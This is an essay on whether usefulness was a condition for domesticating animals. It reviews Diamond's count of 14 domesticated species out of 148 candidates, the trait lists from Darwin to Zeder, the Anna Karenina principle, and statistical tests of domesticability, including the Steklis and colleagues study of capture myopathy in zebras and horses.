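# Usefulness as a condition for domesticating animals, and what it implies for people and advanced AI

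## What is domestication, and how many species were domesticated?

Domestication is a change in a population over generations, as another species comes to control or shape its breeding, food and living conditions. People have domesticated plants, mammals, birds, fish and insects. Dogs, which descend from grey wolves, were the first domestic animals and lived across Eurasia before the last ice age ended. Sheep, goats, cattle and pigs followed in the Near East about 10,000 to 11,000 years ago. People have hunted, caged and hand-reared a vast range of wild animals but have domesticated only a few dozen species. One economic explanation is that a species had to be useful enough to justify keeping it. If this explanation is right, it also bears on how people would fare alongside an advanced AI, meaning a hypothetical AI system that does nearly every mental and physical task better and more cheaply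 than they do.

### Taming, captivity and domestication

Domestication changes the traits that animals inherit, whereas taming changes only the individual. A tamed wild animal loses its fear of people and learns to tolerate handling, but its young inherit none of this and need the same training. Captivity concerns only where and how an animal lives. Tigers, gorillas and polar bears breed readily in zoos but have not become domestic species. A domestic animal need not be gentle. The Spanish fighting bull belongs to a domestic species, while a hand-raised cheetah can be quite tame but is still wild by descent.

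Elephants have worked for people for more than two thousand years without becoming a domestic species, and they are the usual example of the difference between taming and domestication. In the chapter *Zebras, Unhappy Marriages, and the Anna Karenina Principle* of *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond (1997) points out that the elephants that crossed the Alps with Hannibal's army were wild animals that people had caught and tamed, and so are the elephants that still work in Southeast Asia. Their keepers rarely bred them and caught new ones from the wild instead, so the captives never formed a separate population that selection could change over generations.

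### Fourteen of 148, or a few dozen of 5,400

Diamond counted a wild land mammal as a candidate for domestication if it eats plants, or both plants and meat, and weighs more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) on average. He found 148 such species, and people had domesticated 14 of them before the twentieth century. Sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and horses spread around the world. The other nine mattered only in certain regions: the Arabian and the Bactrian camel, the llama and alpaca (which he took to be breeds of one species), the donkey, the reindeer, the water buffalo, the yak, Bali cattle, and the mithan, a domestic form of the wild ox called the gaur.

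| Region | Candidate species | Domesticated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia | 72 | 13 | 18% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 0 | 0% |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All regions | 148 | 14 | 9% |

"Eurasia" in the table includes North Africa for some purposes, so the donkey, whose ancestor is the African wild ass, counts as Eurasian. The American row covers only the species that survived a wave of extinctions about 13,000 years ago. Before then, the Americas may have had almost as many candidates as Africa. Diamond attributes the gap between Eurasia and the other continents mainly to the animals themselves, and argues that a species had to pass every one of several tests, including diet, growth and temperament.

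The rate is much lower when the pool is wider. Milla, Bastida and colleagues (2018), in *Phylogenetic patterns and phenotypic profiles of the species of plants and mammals farmed for food*, started from all the mammals that shared the earth with people of the late Old Stone Age, about 5,400 species. They put the number domesticated for food at 20 to 31, or roughly half of one per cent. This is lower than 9 per cent mostly because the larger pool includes many animals, such as bats, mice and whales, that nobody would have thought of herding. Neither figure measures how often people succeeded when they tried, because that would require a count of the species they seriously tried to domesticate, and no such record exists for prehistory.

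The numerators differ as well, because the compilers had different purposes. Diamond's weight limit excludes the rabbit, guinea pig, ferret, cat and hamster, all of which he acknowledges as domestic, and his restriction to plant-eaters and omnivores excludes the dog. His cut-off date excludes species that people took up only recently. Milla and colleagues set no weight limit but considered only animals farmed for food. They included any species they could show was farmed, treating farming as a sign of at least incipient domestication. Their working list of 27 species therefore includes the moose, the muskox, the common eland (a large African antelope), the African giant rat and the paca, a South American rodent. A stricter compiler would exclude the moose, which few people would call a farm animal.

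The total also depends on where one draws species boundaries. Larson and Fuller (2014), in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, list the llama and the alpaca separately and include birds, carp, honeybees and silkworms, which brings their count to 32 animal species. They also count 35 separate episodes of domestication, because people domesticated some animals more than once, such as the pig in East Asia and in Anatolia. Episodes are hard to count because interbreeding can look like separate domestication in genetic data. Geneticists found that domestic cattle, goats, sheep and horses in different regions carried very different maternal DNA, and many inferred that people in each region had domesticated the local wild animals. But the same pattern could arise if herders brought domestic stock into a new region and the stock mated with wild relatives there. Larson and Fuller call this "introgressive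 capture" and do not count it as domestication, a term they reserve for the initial process in a particular place and time.

Both lists contain only useful animals because of how they were compiled, which matters more for the economic explanation than their disagreements do. Diamond chose his fourteen species from the most economically important class of animals. He set small animals aside because none of them drew ploughs or carried riders, and none rivalled the big mammals as food. Milla and colleagues took only animals that people farm for food. It would therefore be circular to cite the lists as evidence that domestic animals have to be useful. Such evidence would have to cover animals like the hamster, which Diamond mentions as a pet and then drops.

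### Three pathways

In 2012 the archaeologist Melinda Zeder sorted the routes to domestication into three pathways, which Larson and Fuller use to organise their survey. On the commensal pathway, wild animals were drawn to human settlements by waste food, or by the smaller animals that fed on it, and the bolder and less aggressive ones did best there. Dogs, cats, pigeons, guinea pigs and chickens probably came this way. On the prey pathway, hunters began managing herds to keep up the supply of meat, and gradually came to control their breeding. Sheep, goats, cattle, water buffalo, llamas and turkeys belong here. Pigs could fit either pathway, since people hunted them and they also ate human refuse. Only the directed pathway began with a plan to domesticate. People who already had domestic animals captured horses, donkeys and camels for a known use such as transport. Most of the animals domesticated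 in recent centuries came this way, including many farmed fish and the pet hamster, whose whole population descends from a brother and sister caught in the Syrian Desert in 1930. Animals became useful to people at different points on these pathways. Hunters had been eating sheep for millennia before anyone herded them, whereas the wolves that lived near camps may have been of no use to people for a long time.

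### Definitions that answer the question in advance

Specialists have not agreed on what the word should cover, and Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) were still looking for common ground in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. The choice matters here because some definitions settle the role of usefulness before any animal is examined. Diamond defines a domesticated animal as one that people breed selectively in captivity, and so modify from its wild ancestors, for the use of the humans who control its breeding and food supply. He adds that domestication transforms wild animals into "something more useful to humans", and he kept the phrase "more useful to humans" in his 2002 definition. On those terms a useless domestic animal is a contradiction, so no archaeological find could count as one.

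Some definitions of domestication require the keeper to gain something but leave open whether the gain must be material. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, treats domestication as a coevolutionary mutualism, a relationship in which two species shape each other's evolution and both benefit. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, defines it as one species controlling another's fitness (its survival and reproduction) to gain resources or services. He objects that most definitions centre on human intention, playing down unplanned selection and leaving out non-human domesticators, such as the insects that cultivate fungi for food. Neither Zeder's definition nor Purugganan's requires the gain to be meat or labour, so a pet's company might count as a service.

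Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that no existing definition consistently distinguishes domestic populations from others, and that people mistake domestication for a human achievement. They would instead define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to a niche that people have created, and would call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside that niche. This definition requires neither usefulness nor control, but it gives odd results in some cases. The human louse lives only with people, so on a plain reading it would qualify as domestic, which would refute the economic explanation as easily as Diamond's wording confirms it. Arabian camels have gone feral in Australia and survive without keepers, so a strict application might cast doubt on whether they are domestic, although everyone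 regards them as livestock.

If domestication is defined as influence over an animal's breeding, food and living conditions, with no mention of who benefits, then who benefits can be settled by evidence. The weakness of this definition is that influence comes in degrees. Larson and Fuller report that donkeys, horses, goats, sheep and pigs kept interbreeding with their wild relatives long after people had begun to keep them, and that reindeer still do. A herder could feed and guard a herd whose calves had wild fathers. Such a herd didn't become domestic in any single generation, so any list that sorts species into domesticated and wild relies on some unstated judgement about where to draw the line.

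### What it would mean for usefulness to be a condition

Whether an animal repays its keeping depends on its material return and its keeping cost. The material return is the food, fibre, labour, transport, protection or information that the keeper gets from the kept. The keeper is whichever species, group or system feeds, confines or protects the other. The keeping cost covers food, space, labour and danger, plus what those resources would have yielded in another use. For example, grain that goes to a pig could have fed a person.

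In the narrow sense, an animal is useful if it yields a material return. A looser sense would count any benefit, including pleasure, prestige or religious merit, but it would make the economic explanation almost impossible to refute. If a household feeds a hamster that provides neither food nor work, a defender can say the household must enjoy it and cite the feeding as proof. Under the narrow sense, the explanation is worth testing because it could turn out to be false. The narrow sense also separates a keeper who wants wool, and would accept it from any source, from one who is attached to the animal. The two may behave quite differently when costs rise.

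Even in the narrow sense, "a species had to be useful" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. One is that people begin to keep a species only if they expect a material return from it. The commensal pathway is a problem for this claim, because those animals began living around people before anyone had decided to keep them.

The claim about establishing a domestic population is that captives form a lasting one only if they are useful, because someone has to feed breeding stock for many generations. The animals also have to respond to being bred in captivity. Hunters in the Near East managed gazelles by sparing females so that the herds would last, but gazelles never became domestic. Larson and Fuller attribute this to the gazelle's lack of the necessary prerequisites, which would mean the obstacle was low domesticability (how readily a wild species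 can be domesticated, judged by traits it had beforehand). A lack of usefulness can hardly explain it, because people hunted gazelles keenly for meat.

The claim about continuing is that people keep a population only as long as doing so is worthwhile. That depends largely on how it compares with substitutes, meaning any other animal, machine or method that meets the same need. People in what is now Libya once penned and herded Barbary sheep, a wild North African relative of sheep and goats. According to Larson and Fuller, they abandoned the practice after domestic sheep and goats arrived from western Eurasia, some 8,000 to 7,500 years ago. The Barbary sheep were presumably still as good a source of meat as before, but a better one had arrived. The timing suggests that the domestic animals displaced them, although the order of events alone cannot prove it.

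Each of these claims is about a necessary condition, one without which the outcome does not occur. Usefulness is plainly not a sufficient condition, because it does not guarantee a domestic population. Working elephants, for example, are useful but still wild. They do not refute the claim that usefulness is necessary, which would take an animal domesticated without material return. One well-documented example of such an animal would refute the strict claim, but it would be only weak evidence against the claim that usefulness greatly improves a species' chances. Testing that weaker claim requires comparing many species, including those that people never domesticated.

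## What traits are said to make an animal domesticable?

Most writers who have asked why people domesticated so few species have answered with a list of traits that a wild animal needed beforehand. Nearly all the lists include living in groups and tolerating people, but writers disagree about whether to include usefulness. Charles Darwin and Francis Galton included it in the nineteenth century, while the best-known later lists, drawn up by biologists and archaeologists, do not.

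### From Darwin to Zeder

*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) compares six of these lists. According to the paper, Darwin thought an animal had to be social, so that it would accept a person as the leader of its herd or family, and had to stay fertile under artificial conditions, but he ranked both traits below its general utility. Darwin's own wording was milder. He wrote that an animal would not have been worth the labour of domestication, at least in early times, unless it was of service to people. By limiting the claim to early times, he left open that later, richer keepers might keep an animal that did nothing for them.

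Five years before Darwin published those remarks, Galton (1863) argued for eight conditions in *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals*. In *Domestication of Animals* (1883), he cut them to six. An animal had to be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend. He dropped the requirements that the species be abundant in the wild and that the local people be hunters, which concerned circumstances rather than the animal. He also replaced "gregarious" with the broader "easy to tend".

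Galton gave practical reasons for each condition. An animal had to be hardy because one that needed much care "would never be worth its keep". Without some attachment to people, it would fret itself to death or escape. It had to like comfort because life in the wild was so anxious. He reckoned that every antelope in South Africa, where he had travelled, had to run for its life once every day or two. Some animals seemed to enjoy that excitement and would never come back once they got loose, but a comfort-loving animal might return even to a keeper who had beaten it. Herd animals were easy to tend because a herdsman who saw one ox in the forest knew that the rest were close by.

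Francis Galton called usefulness a "very obvious condition", but he thought it depended on where the keeper lived. He argued that Africans did not keep elephants partly because much of the continent was open grassland that suited oxen, and someone who caught a young elephant there could not feed it, whereas in India this was easy. He generalized too much about Africa, but an animal's usefulness does depend on its surroundings and on the alternatives, so it is not a trait of the species like litter size. That may be one reason why later researchers, who were looking for biological traits, left it out.

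In the twentieth century, students of animal behaviour took up the question. E. B. Hale listed "behavioural preadaptations" in mammals and birds, meaning habits that had evolved in the wild and happened to suit life with people. Edward Price put more weight on how flexibly an animal develops. A species whose young can adjust to many environments can also adjust to a pen, and it needs to adjust less if the pen resembles its wild habitat.

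Diamond then named six obstacles to domestication: diet, slow growth, trouble breeding in captivity, a nasty disposition, a tendency to panic and an unsuitable social structure. Zeder returned to Hale and Price and grouped the favourable traits into five clusters, covering social structure, sexual behaviour, the bond between parents and young, the response to humans, and feeding and habitat. Her ideal species lives in large mixed groups with a hierarchy and mates promiscuously. Its young develop early and bond by imprinting. The species lets people come close, eats a wide range of foods and does not seek shelter.

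Steklis and colleagues say that Zeder does not explain how each trait helps, although the reason is easy to guess for some of them. If one male mates with many females, for example, a herder can slaughter most of the young males for meat and still have as many lambs the next year.

| Requirement | Darwin | Galton (1883) | Diamond | Zeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in groups | Yes | Yes, as "easy to tend" | Yes | Yes |
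| Tolerates people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breeds in captivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mating habits only |
| Eats what a keeper can supply | No | Partly, as "hardy" | Yes | Yes |
| Grows fast | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is useful to people | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Groen Kennisnet's *Prerequisites for domestication* (2024), a page from a Dutch textbook on animal breeding, also leaves out usefulness. It gives four requirements: the animal must adapt to the feed it gets, survive and breed in confinement, be naturally calm, and accept humans as its superiors.

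### Diamond's six obstacles

Diamond's list of obstacles to domestication is the best known. Each obstacle has a plausible mechanism and convincingly explains why some species were not domesticated, but for each, at least one animal seems to have been domesticated despite it.

His argument about diet is that carnivores take too much food to raise, because an animal turns only roughly a tenth of the weight of its food into its own body. A farmer needs about 10,000 pounds of fodder to raise a 1,000-pound cow. A 1,000-pound carnivore needs about 10,000 pounds of meat, or ten such cows, which together need about 100,000 pounds of fodder. A farmer who wants meat would do better to eat the cows. Diet also rules out some plant-eaters, such as the koala, which eats little except eucalyptus leaves.

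People domesticated cats and ferrets, though both eat meat. By the same arithmetic, a ten-pound cat needs 100 pounds of meat, or 1,000 pounds of fodder, to reach full size. That is ten times as much fodder per pound as a cow needs, but only a tenth as much in total. A cat that lives on mice needs almost no food from its keeper, and nobody keeps it for its meat. The food requirement is therefore a reason against raising carnivores for meat or keeping very large ones for any purpose, but it doesn't prevent people from keeping small hunters.

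The calculation can also overstate how much human food it takes to raise a cow. PBS's *The Story Of... Cattle*, a popular summary of Diamond's argument, points out that cattle eat the inedible by-products of wheat, barley and rice. If the fodder is straw, or grass from land too poor to plough, people could not have eaten the 10,000 pounds themselves.

Slow growth matters because a farmer has to feed an animal for years before getting anything back. Diamond's examples are gorillas and elephants, which take up to fifteen years to reach adult size. Cattle, according to PBS, take two or three. Camels fit this rule poorly. A female dromedary carries her calf for about thirteen months and usually bears one only every second year, so a herd grows slowly. But a camel carries loads and gives milk for many years, however quickly it put on weight. Steklis and colleagues also note that more recent data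 count against the idea that slow growth is an obstacle.

Some species will not breed in captivity. Rulers in India had large numbers of cheetahs for hunting but had to keep catching wild ones. In the wild, several males may chase a female for days, and Diamond suggested that she needs this courtship before she can ovulate. He also cited the vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama with very fine wool. Modern attempts to ranch it had failed, he said, because of its long courtship and quarrelsome males. Genetic studies have since traced the alpaca mainly to the vicuña, which suggests that herders in the Andes overcame this obstacle thousands of years ago. Galton had made a similar mistake when he named the alpaca among the animals that were "hardly to be domesticated".

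Diamond's clearest example of a nasty disposition is the grizzly bear. It eats mostly plants and grows fast, so it could be a good source of meat. The Ainu of Japan reared bear cubs for a ritual, but killed and ate them at about a year old, before the bears became too dangerous. Diamond also put zebras, hippopotamuses and African buffalo in this category.

Dangerous animals are expensive to keep, even for wealthy owners. Discover's *Playing God at the Zoo* reported that elephants needed their own full-time keepers and strong barriers, and killed an average of two keepers a year in North American zoos, circuses and private facilities.

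The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, would have been a poor candidate on this test. It stood more than six feet tall at the shoulder, and Julius Caesar wrote that the aurochs of the German forests attacked any person or animal they saw and that nobody could tame even those caught as calves. People domesticated the aurochs anyway, and Galton described how herders could have changed its temper without meaning to. The cattle-keepers he had watched in southern Africa slaughtered their wildest animals first, so the tamest lived longer and left more calves.

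Domestication therefore probably produced much of the docility of modern cattle, so that docility cannot explain why people chose the aurochs. PBS overlooks this when it cites the modern cow's "sweet-natured temperament" as a reason for the choice. The right animal to judge is the wild ancestor, but for most domestic species the ancestor is either extinct or survives only in populations that people have hunted for millennia.

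An animal that is not aggressive may still panic. Gazelles bolt when people approach, can clear high fences, and may batter themselves to death against a barrier. Many species of deer are similar, yet people keep reindeer. Galton was told that in Lapland even the tamest animals of some herds looked wild, and that their owners had to lasso them for milking. When the reindeer took fright, they made for the hills. The herds were "too precious to be discarded", in Galton's words, so the herders gave up trying to hold them in one place and followed them between the mountains and the coast as the seasons changed.

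The last obstacle is social structure. Diamond argued that the best candidates live in herds with a clear order of dominance and share their range with other herds. A person can then lead the herd, and a farmer can pen separate herds together without constant fighting. Many antelopes fail because the males defend territories in the breeding season. The bighorn sheep of North America also fails, though it closely resembles the mouflon, the wild ancestor of domestic sheep. According to Diamond, it lacks the mouflon's habit of submitting to dominant animals.

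Cats and ferrets also fail this test, since both are solitary and territorial in the wild. Galton accepted the cat as an exception to his rule about herd animals. Diamond's explanation for both was that people wanted them as solitary hunters or pets, not as herds to raise for food. This is reasonable, but it means that a solitary nature is an obstacle only for certain uses, so usefulness is again a factor in an account that had left it out.

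### One failure is enough

Diamond called his argument the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening of the novel, where Tolstoy writes that all happy families are alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A marriage can fail over money, children or religion even if it is sound in other ways. Similarly, a species had to meet every requirement to be domesticated. A fast-growing, plant-eating animal that breeds well in a pen is still no use as livestock if it regularly kills its keepers.

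The principle explains how domesticable species can be rare even if each required trait is common. If each of the six traits occurs in 67.5 per cent of species, independently of the others, then about 9.5 per cent of species (0.675 to the sixth power) have all six. Of Diamond's 148 candidates, about 100 would have the first trait, 67 the first two, and then 46, 31, 21 and finally 14 as each remaining trait is added. Fourteen is the number people domesticated.

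This shows that the principle could produce Diamond's total, but it is not evidence that his six obstacles are the right ones. With six tests, a pass rate of 67.5 per cent for each gives 14, and a list of any length has some pass rate that would do the same. It would be about 55 per cent for four tests, or about 71 per cent for seven if usefulness were added.

The traits are also related. Large animals tend to grow slowly, eat more and do more damage when angry, so body size alone affects several of Diamond's tests. Steklis and colleagues argue that predators also affect several traits. Hoofed animals that evolved among many large predators tend to be more vigilant and aggressive, flee from further away and run faster. A species with this history is likely to fail the tests for both disposition and panic.

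If those two obstacles always occurred together, there would be only five separate tests, and each would have to exclude more species, with about 62 per cent passing. If all six always occurred together, the list would amount to a single test that 9.5 per cent of species passed.

Some traits that favour domestication conflict with each other. Living in herds is partly a defence against predators, so predation may make a species both more sociable and more nervous. According to Steklis and colleagues, hoofed species with a larger minimum group size are more prone to capture myopathy, severe and often fatal muscle and heart damage in animals that people have chased, caught or handled. A species with a suitable social structure may therefore be more likely to panic too easily to be domesticated. This would make domesticable species rarer than multiplying the separate odds of each trait suggests.

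Related species inherit similar traits, so the 148 candidates are not independent of each other either. Ten of Diamond's fourteen successes belong to three groups: cattle and their close kin (the water buffalo, yak, mithan and Bali cattle), the camel family, and the horse family. The fourteen are therefore weaker evidence for any list of traits than they appear to be.

Another weakness is that the principle is hard to refute case by case. Every wild species has some awkward trait, and a writer who knows that people never domesticated it can always name that trait as the reason. If a domestic species has the same trait, the writer can say that the trait was mild or that people kept the animal for another purpose. Diamond's explanation also assumes that people gave each species a fair trial. Galton stated this assumption openly, writing that every animal had "had its chance of being domesticated".

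### Costs without returns

Most of the obstacles to domestication that Diamond lists make an animal more expensive to keep. Diet and slow growth determine how much food an animal needs before its keeper gets anything from it. Bad-tempered animals injure people and take more labour to handle, while animals that panic need more fencing and are more likely to die. A species that does not live in manageable herds needs more herders for the same number of animals.

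Captive breeding fits this description less well. Some keepers have been willing to bear the expense of catching replacements from the wild, as elephant keepers did. But animals that do not breed in captivity will never become a domestic population, however much their keepers spend.

Whether an animal is "worth its keep", in Galton's phrase, depends on its return as well as its cost. Let *R* be the material return from an animal over its life and *C* the cost of keeping it. Keeping it is worthwhile if *R* is greater than *C*, and it is the best choice only if *R* − *C* is at least as large as for any substitute. Suppose one species costs 10 units to keep and returns 15, while another costs 4 and returns 3. A farmer would choose the first, even though the second is cheaper and easier to keep and so does better on a list of obstacles.

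The Anna Karenina principle treats the obstacles to domestication as strict requirements, so no merit can make up for a failure. If they are only drawbacks, a large enough benefit can outweigh them, and the troublesome domestic animals suggest that it often did. People put up with the reindeer's panics because it fed and clothed them in places where few other animals could live, and with the camel's slow growth because it could cross deserts.

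Some animals may be so hard to domesticate that no plausible benefit would justify the effort. The gazelle, which Near Eastern hunters managed but never domesticated, may be an example. A trait that tends to kill an animal when people pen it almost rules out domestication in practice.

How hard an animal is to keep also depends on the keeper's experience. Zeder suggested that species on the directed pathway, such as the horse and the donkey, probably had few of the favourable traits, because people who already kept livestock knew how to work around the difficulties. So an animal that was too troublesome for the first farmers could have been worth keeping a few thousand years later, even if the animal itself had not changed.

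Diamond and Zeder both include returns in their definitions of domestication, Diamond as usefulness to people and Zeder as mutual benefit, so they had no need to list them again among the traits. PBS, writing for a general audience, mentions returns explicitly, saying that an animal had to be large "to be worth the effort" and that "domestication has an economic incentive".

Fuller and Denham (2022) describe the conclusions of working groups that met in the 2010s to discuss why agriculture arose more than once. The groups attributed this partly to farming's energy benefits, including a more dependable food supply and less time spent searching for wild protein. They also listed preconditions, one of which was that future farmers lived alongside a species whose genes or behaviour already suited it to domestication.

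A list of obstacles covers only what makes an animal hard to keep, so it cannot distinguish wild species that people were unable to keep from those they had no reason to keep. A calm, fast-growing herd animal that bred well in a pen would pass all six of Diamond's tests, but people might still have left it wild if it was easy to hunt or if they already had sheep.

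## Do those traits predict which species were domesticated?

Darwin, Galton, Diamond and Zeder based their lists largely on what domestic animals have in common. To test such a list, a researcher also has to check how many wild species share those traits, and to account for how closely the species are related, which can otherwise inflate the evidence. Two groups have tried this for mammals. Milla and colleagues compared farm mammals with wild ones, and Steklis and colleagues compared 65 species of hoofed mammal. Only one of the proposed obstacles, a severe reaction to capture, reached statistical significance, and the data behind it are weak.

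### Why related species are not separate cases

The dromedary, the Bactrian camel, the llama and the alpaca are all domestic, and all walk on soft padded feet, which almost no other hoofed animals have. They inherited these feet from a common ancestor, along with many other traits, and any of those shared traits could be the one that mattered for domestication. The four species are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a simple count would overstate the evidence that padded feet help.

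Ordinary regression, the usual way of estimating how strongly one thing predicts another, assumes that each species departs from the predicted value independently of the rest. If relatives depart together, the method counts the same accident several times and understates the margin of error. A phylogenetic regression uses the evolutionary family tree to correct for this. In its common form, it expects the departures of species *i* and *j* to vary together by an amount

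σ² × λ × *t*ᵢⱼ

where σ² is the rate at which the departures build up over time, *t*ᵢⱼ is the length of time for which the two species had the same ancestors, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the expression is zero for every pair, and the method becomes ordinary regression. At λ = 1 close relatives should resemble each other as much as their shared history implies, so four camels count for much less than four unrelated animals. The program estimates λ together with the effects of the traits.

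The correction cannot make up for the small number of independent cases. It also cannot separate the effect of a trait that related species share from the effect of their shared circumstances. Cattle, yak and water buffalo are similar in build, but they also suit similar uses, and a herder who knew one would have had some idea of what to do with another.

How closely domestic mammals cluster on the family tree is uncertain. Milla and colleagues found farm mammals in only ten families, and about 40 per cent of the species belonged to one of them, the bovids (cattle, sheep, goats and antelopes). Food and forage crops, by contrast, came from 120 plant families. In *Behind the paper*, a short account of the project, the team concluded that livestock come from "a few, clustered lineages", but the statistics are less clear. For the share of each mammal family that people domesticated, the best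 estimate of λ, which measures how strongly related families resemble each other, was 0.996. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.005 to 0.999, almost the whole possible range. A model that treated the families as unrelated also fitted the data better than one that assumed a strong resemblance between related families.

### Did people choose fast-growing animals?

Milla and colleagues then compared the traits of farm mammals with those of wild ones. Their introduction gives 23 domesticated and 885 wild species, but their methods section gives 480 species in total, which would leave 457 wild ones. They compared adult weight, newborn weight, and basal metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses at rest) after correcting for body size. To account for shared ancestry, they simulated traits changing at random along the family tree and checked how often this alone produced a gap between farm and wild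 mammals as wide as the real one.

Farm mammals were larger than wild ones, bore larger young and had lower metabolic rates. The pattern held for ruminants and non-ruminants separately. The team inferred that livestock have moderate to slow life histories, meaning they mature fairly late, bear few but large young and live fairly long. This appears to contradict Diamond's claim that slow growth was an obstacle to domestication. Steklis and colleagues seem to have had this result in mind when they mentioned contrary data.

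This finding does not refute Diamond, partly because he made a different comparison. Most mammals are small, and a cow grows slowly next to a mouse. Diamond was comparing large animals, among which a cow grows much faster than a gorilla or an elephant. Testing his claim would require comparing the time to maturity among large mammals only. Milla and colleagues also inferred growth from metabolic rate rather than measuring it, and wrote only that a low rate "might entail" slow growth.

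The livestock in the sample are also present-day animals, which people have bred for thousands of years. Milla and colleagues point out that many species became smaller under domestication, so their ancestors must have been large already. That is a good argument about size, but metabolic rate could have changed in either direction. Domestic ruminants also fell mostly outside the range of the wild ruminants in the sample, which we wouldn't expect if people had simply picked certain animals from that range. Either farming changed them, or the sample lacked wild species like their ancestors.

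Milla and colleagues recommended comparing livestock with their wild ancestors. *Evolution of crop phenotypic spaces through domestication* (2026) has since made this kind of comparison for plants, covering 226 traits in 13 crops and their wild forms. The share of measured traits that differed ranged from 26 per cent in melon to about 90 per cent in the common bean, so a modern crop can be a good or a very poor guide to the plant that people first grew. For animals, ANU Reporter's *study offers new clues on domestication* describes a comparison of dogs, pigs, goats, llamas, alpacas and horses with their wild counterparts. The underlying pattern of skull development seems to have survived domestication, with some flexibility, but this has no direct bearing on growth or metabolism.

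The choice of species probably also affected the result. Including marginal farm animals such as the moose and the muskox raises the average size of the livestock, but we can learn little from them about what the first herders needed.

The size difference may still reflect what keepers wanted. According to Milla and colleagues, a mammal cannot easily combine a large body with fast growth for its weight, and although farmers would like both, they seem to have chosen size. If so, they accepted slower growth in return for more meat or milk from each animal. But the study covered only animals farmed for food, so body size may simply be a rough measure of how much food each animal provides.

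### Capture myopathy

Steklis and colleagues restricted their study to hoofed mammals, which include most domestic species. They scored each species 0 if it remained wild, 1 if it followed the commensal or prey pathway to domestication, and 2 if it followed the directed pathway. They used a phylogenetic regression to estimate how four traits together affected the score. They used capture myopathy to represent the animal's reaction to people.

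| Trait | Expected effect on score | Estimated effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | Raises it | 0.060 | 0.132 | 0.654 |
| Diet breadth | Raises it | −0.224 | 0.118 | 0.064 |
| Gregariousness | Raises it | 0.304 | 0.166 | 0.073 |
| Capture myopathy | Lowers it | −0.278 | 0.134 | 0.042 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the trait had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only capture myopathy had a significant result. Species prone to it scored about 0.28 points lower than others on the scale from 0 to 2.

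Steklis and colleagues concluded that the other traits did not contribute significantly, but their table gives little reason to rank capture myopathy far above gregariousness or diet. The p-value for capture myopathy was just below the significance threshold, and those for gregariousness and diet were just above it. The estimate for gregariousness was in the direction that Diamond and Zeder would expect, but species with broader diets tended to score lower, although Zeder's ideal animal eats a wide range of foods. All four traits together explained 21 per cent of the variation in the scores, so most of it was due to other causes or chance.

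Body mass had almost no effect, but size may still have mattered. If larger animals provide more but also take more resources to keep, the two effects could cancel out in a regression that measures neither.

The data on capture myopathy are a greater problem. In *The evolution of capture myopathy in hooved mammals*, Blumstein, Buckner and colleagues (2015) scored a species as susceptible if they found a published report of an animal dying from the condition, and as not susceptible if they found none. They warned that researchers greatly underestimate how common the condition is, because few carcasses are examined thoroughly and some animals die unseen after release. They thought it might affect most or even all captured animals to some degree.

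The scores therefore depend partly on how often people chase and capture a species, and how closely they study the deaths. This could bias the result in either direction. A wild antelope that nobody has tried to capture counts as not susceptible, which would hide a real link between the condition and staying wild. Domestic cows are rarely chased and netted, so they are unlikely to appear in a report, which would create a link where none exists. Racehorses can suffer similar muscle breakdown after hard exercise, but this would probably not count, because the search was for deaths connected with capture.

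Domestication could also have produced the trait, as with the docility of cattle. If herders lost the animals that reacted worst to handling and bred from the rest, a domestic species might lack the condition even though its wild ancestor was as vulnerable to it as zebras are.

The link between capture myopathy and group size is weak too. If it were real, sociable animals would be harder to catch and keep. Blumstein and colleagues tested 13 traits, and four, including minimum group size, seemed to predict the condition. Testing many traits produces some apparent links by chance, and none of the four remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They called their results exploratory.

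### Why horses and asses but not zebras?

Steklis and colleagues began their project because they could find no obvious difference in social life that would explain why people domesticated horses and asses but not zebras. Plains zebras, like horses, live in harems of females with a single stallion and have a dominance hierarchy. Grevy's zebra, the largest zebra species, lives in loose groups whose membership keeps changing, as does the African wild ass, the ancestor of the donkey. Male wild asses defend territories and the females have little or no hierarchy, so by Diamond's test of social structure the ass should have been a worse candidate than the plains zebra. This comparison doesn't depend on the regression, and it is good evidence that social structure does not explain why zebras weren't domesticated.

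Their alternative explanation is that predators shaped how these animals respond to danger. Zebras evolved, and still live, among lions, hyenas and other large hunters. A violent physical response to danger helped them escape but made them prone to capture myopathy when people chased or held them. In Europe and much of western Asia, most of the predators that hunted horses and asses died out. Animals there no longer needed such an extreme response and lost it, which made them easier to domesticate.

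*Conserving wildlife in a changing world*, a review of capture myopathy, rejects the idea that the condition evolved because it helps prey to die quickly, since an animal that dies sooner leaves no more offspring. It also points out that people may chase an animal for much longer than a predator would. These points don't count against the account by Steklis and colleagues if the condition is only a by-product of a response that works well in short chases. People would then trigger the condition because they chase animals for longer than predators usually do.

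To support the account, the researchers compared six regions and found a correlation of −0.972 between the share of predators lost and the number of horse-family species with capture myopathy. That is close to a perfect negative correlation of −1, but it is based on very few species. East and southern Africa each had two susceptible species, all of them zebras, and the other four regions had none. The plains zebra was counted in both African regions. The correlation therefore treats close relatives as independent cases, which the main regression was meant to avoid.

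The African wild ass does not fit easily either. It lived in East Africa as well as in North Africa and the Levant, and the researchers list the lion among its living predators. Yet it is classed as free of capture myopathy, and people domesticated it.

Timing is another difficulty. In the researchers' own table, Europe had five kinds of large carnivore during the ice ages, the same number as East Africa. Horses were common prey in Europe, where hyenas survived until about 22,000 years ago. At Solutré in France, Stone Age hunters drove wild horses into a dead end and speared them. If horses lost their vulnerability because they were no longer under threat, they probably had to do so in the relatively short time between losing these predators and being domesticated. That is possible, but nobody has shown it happened.

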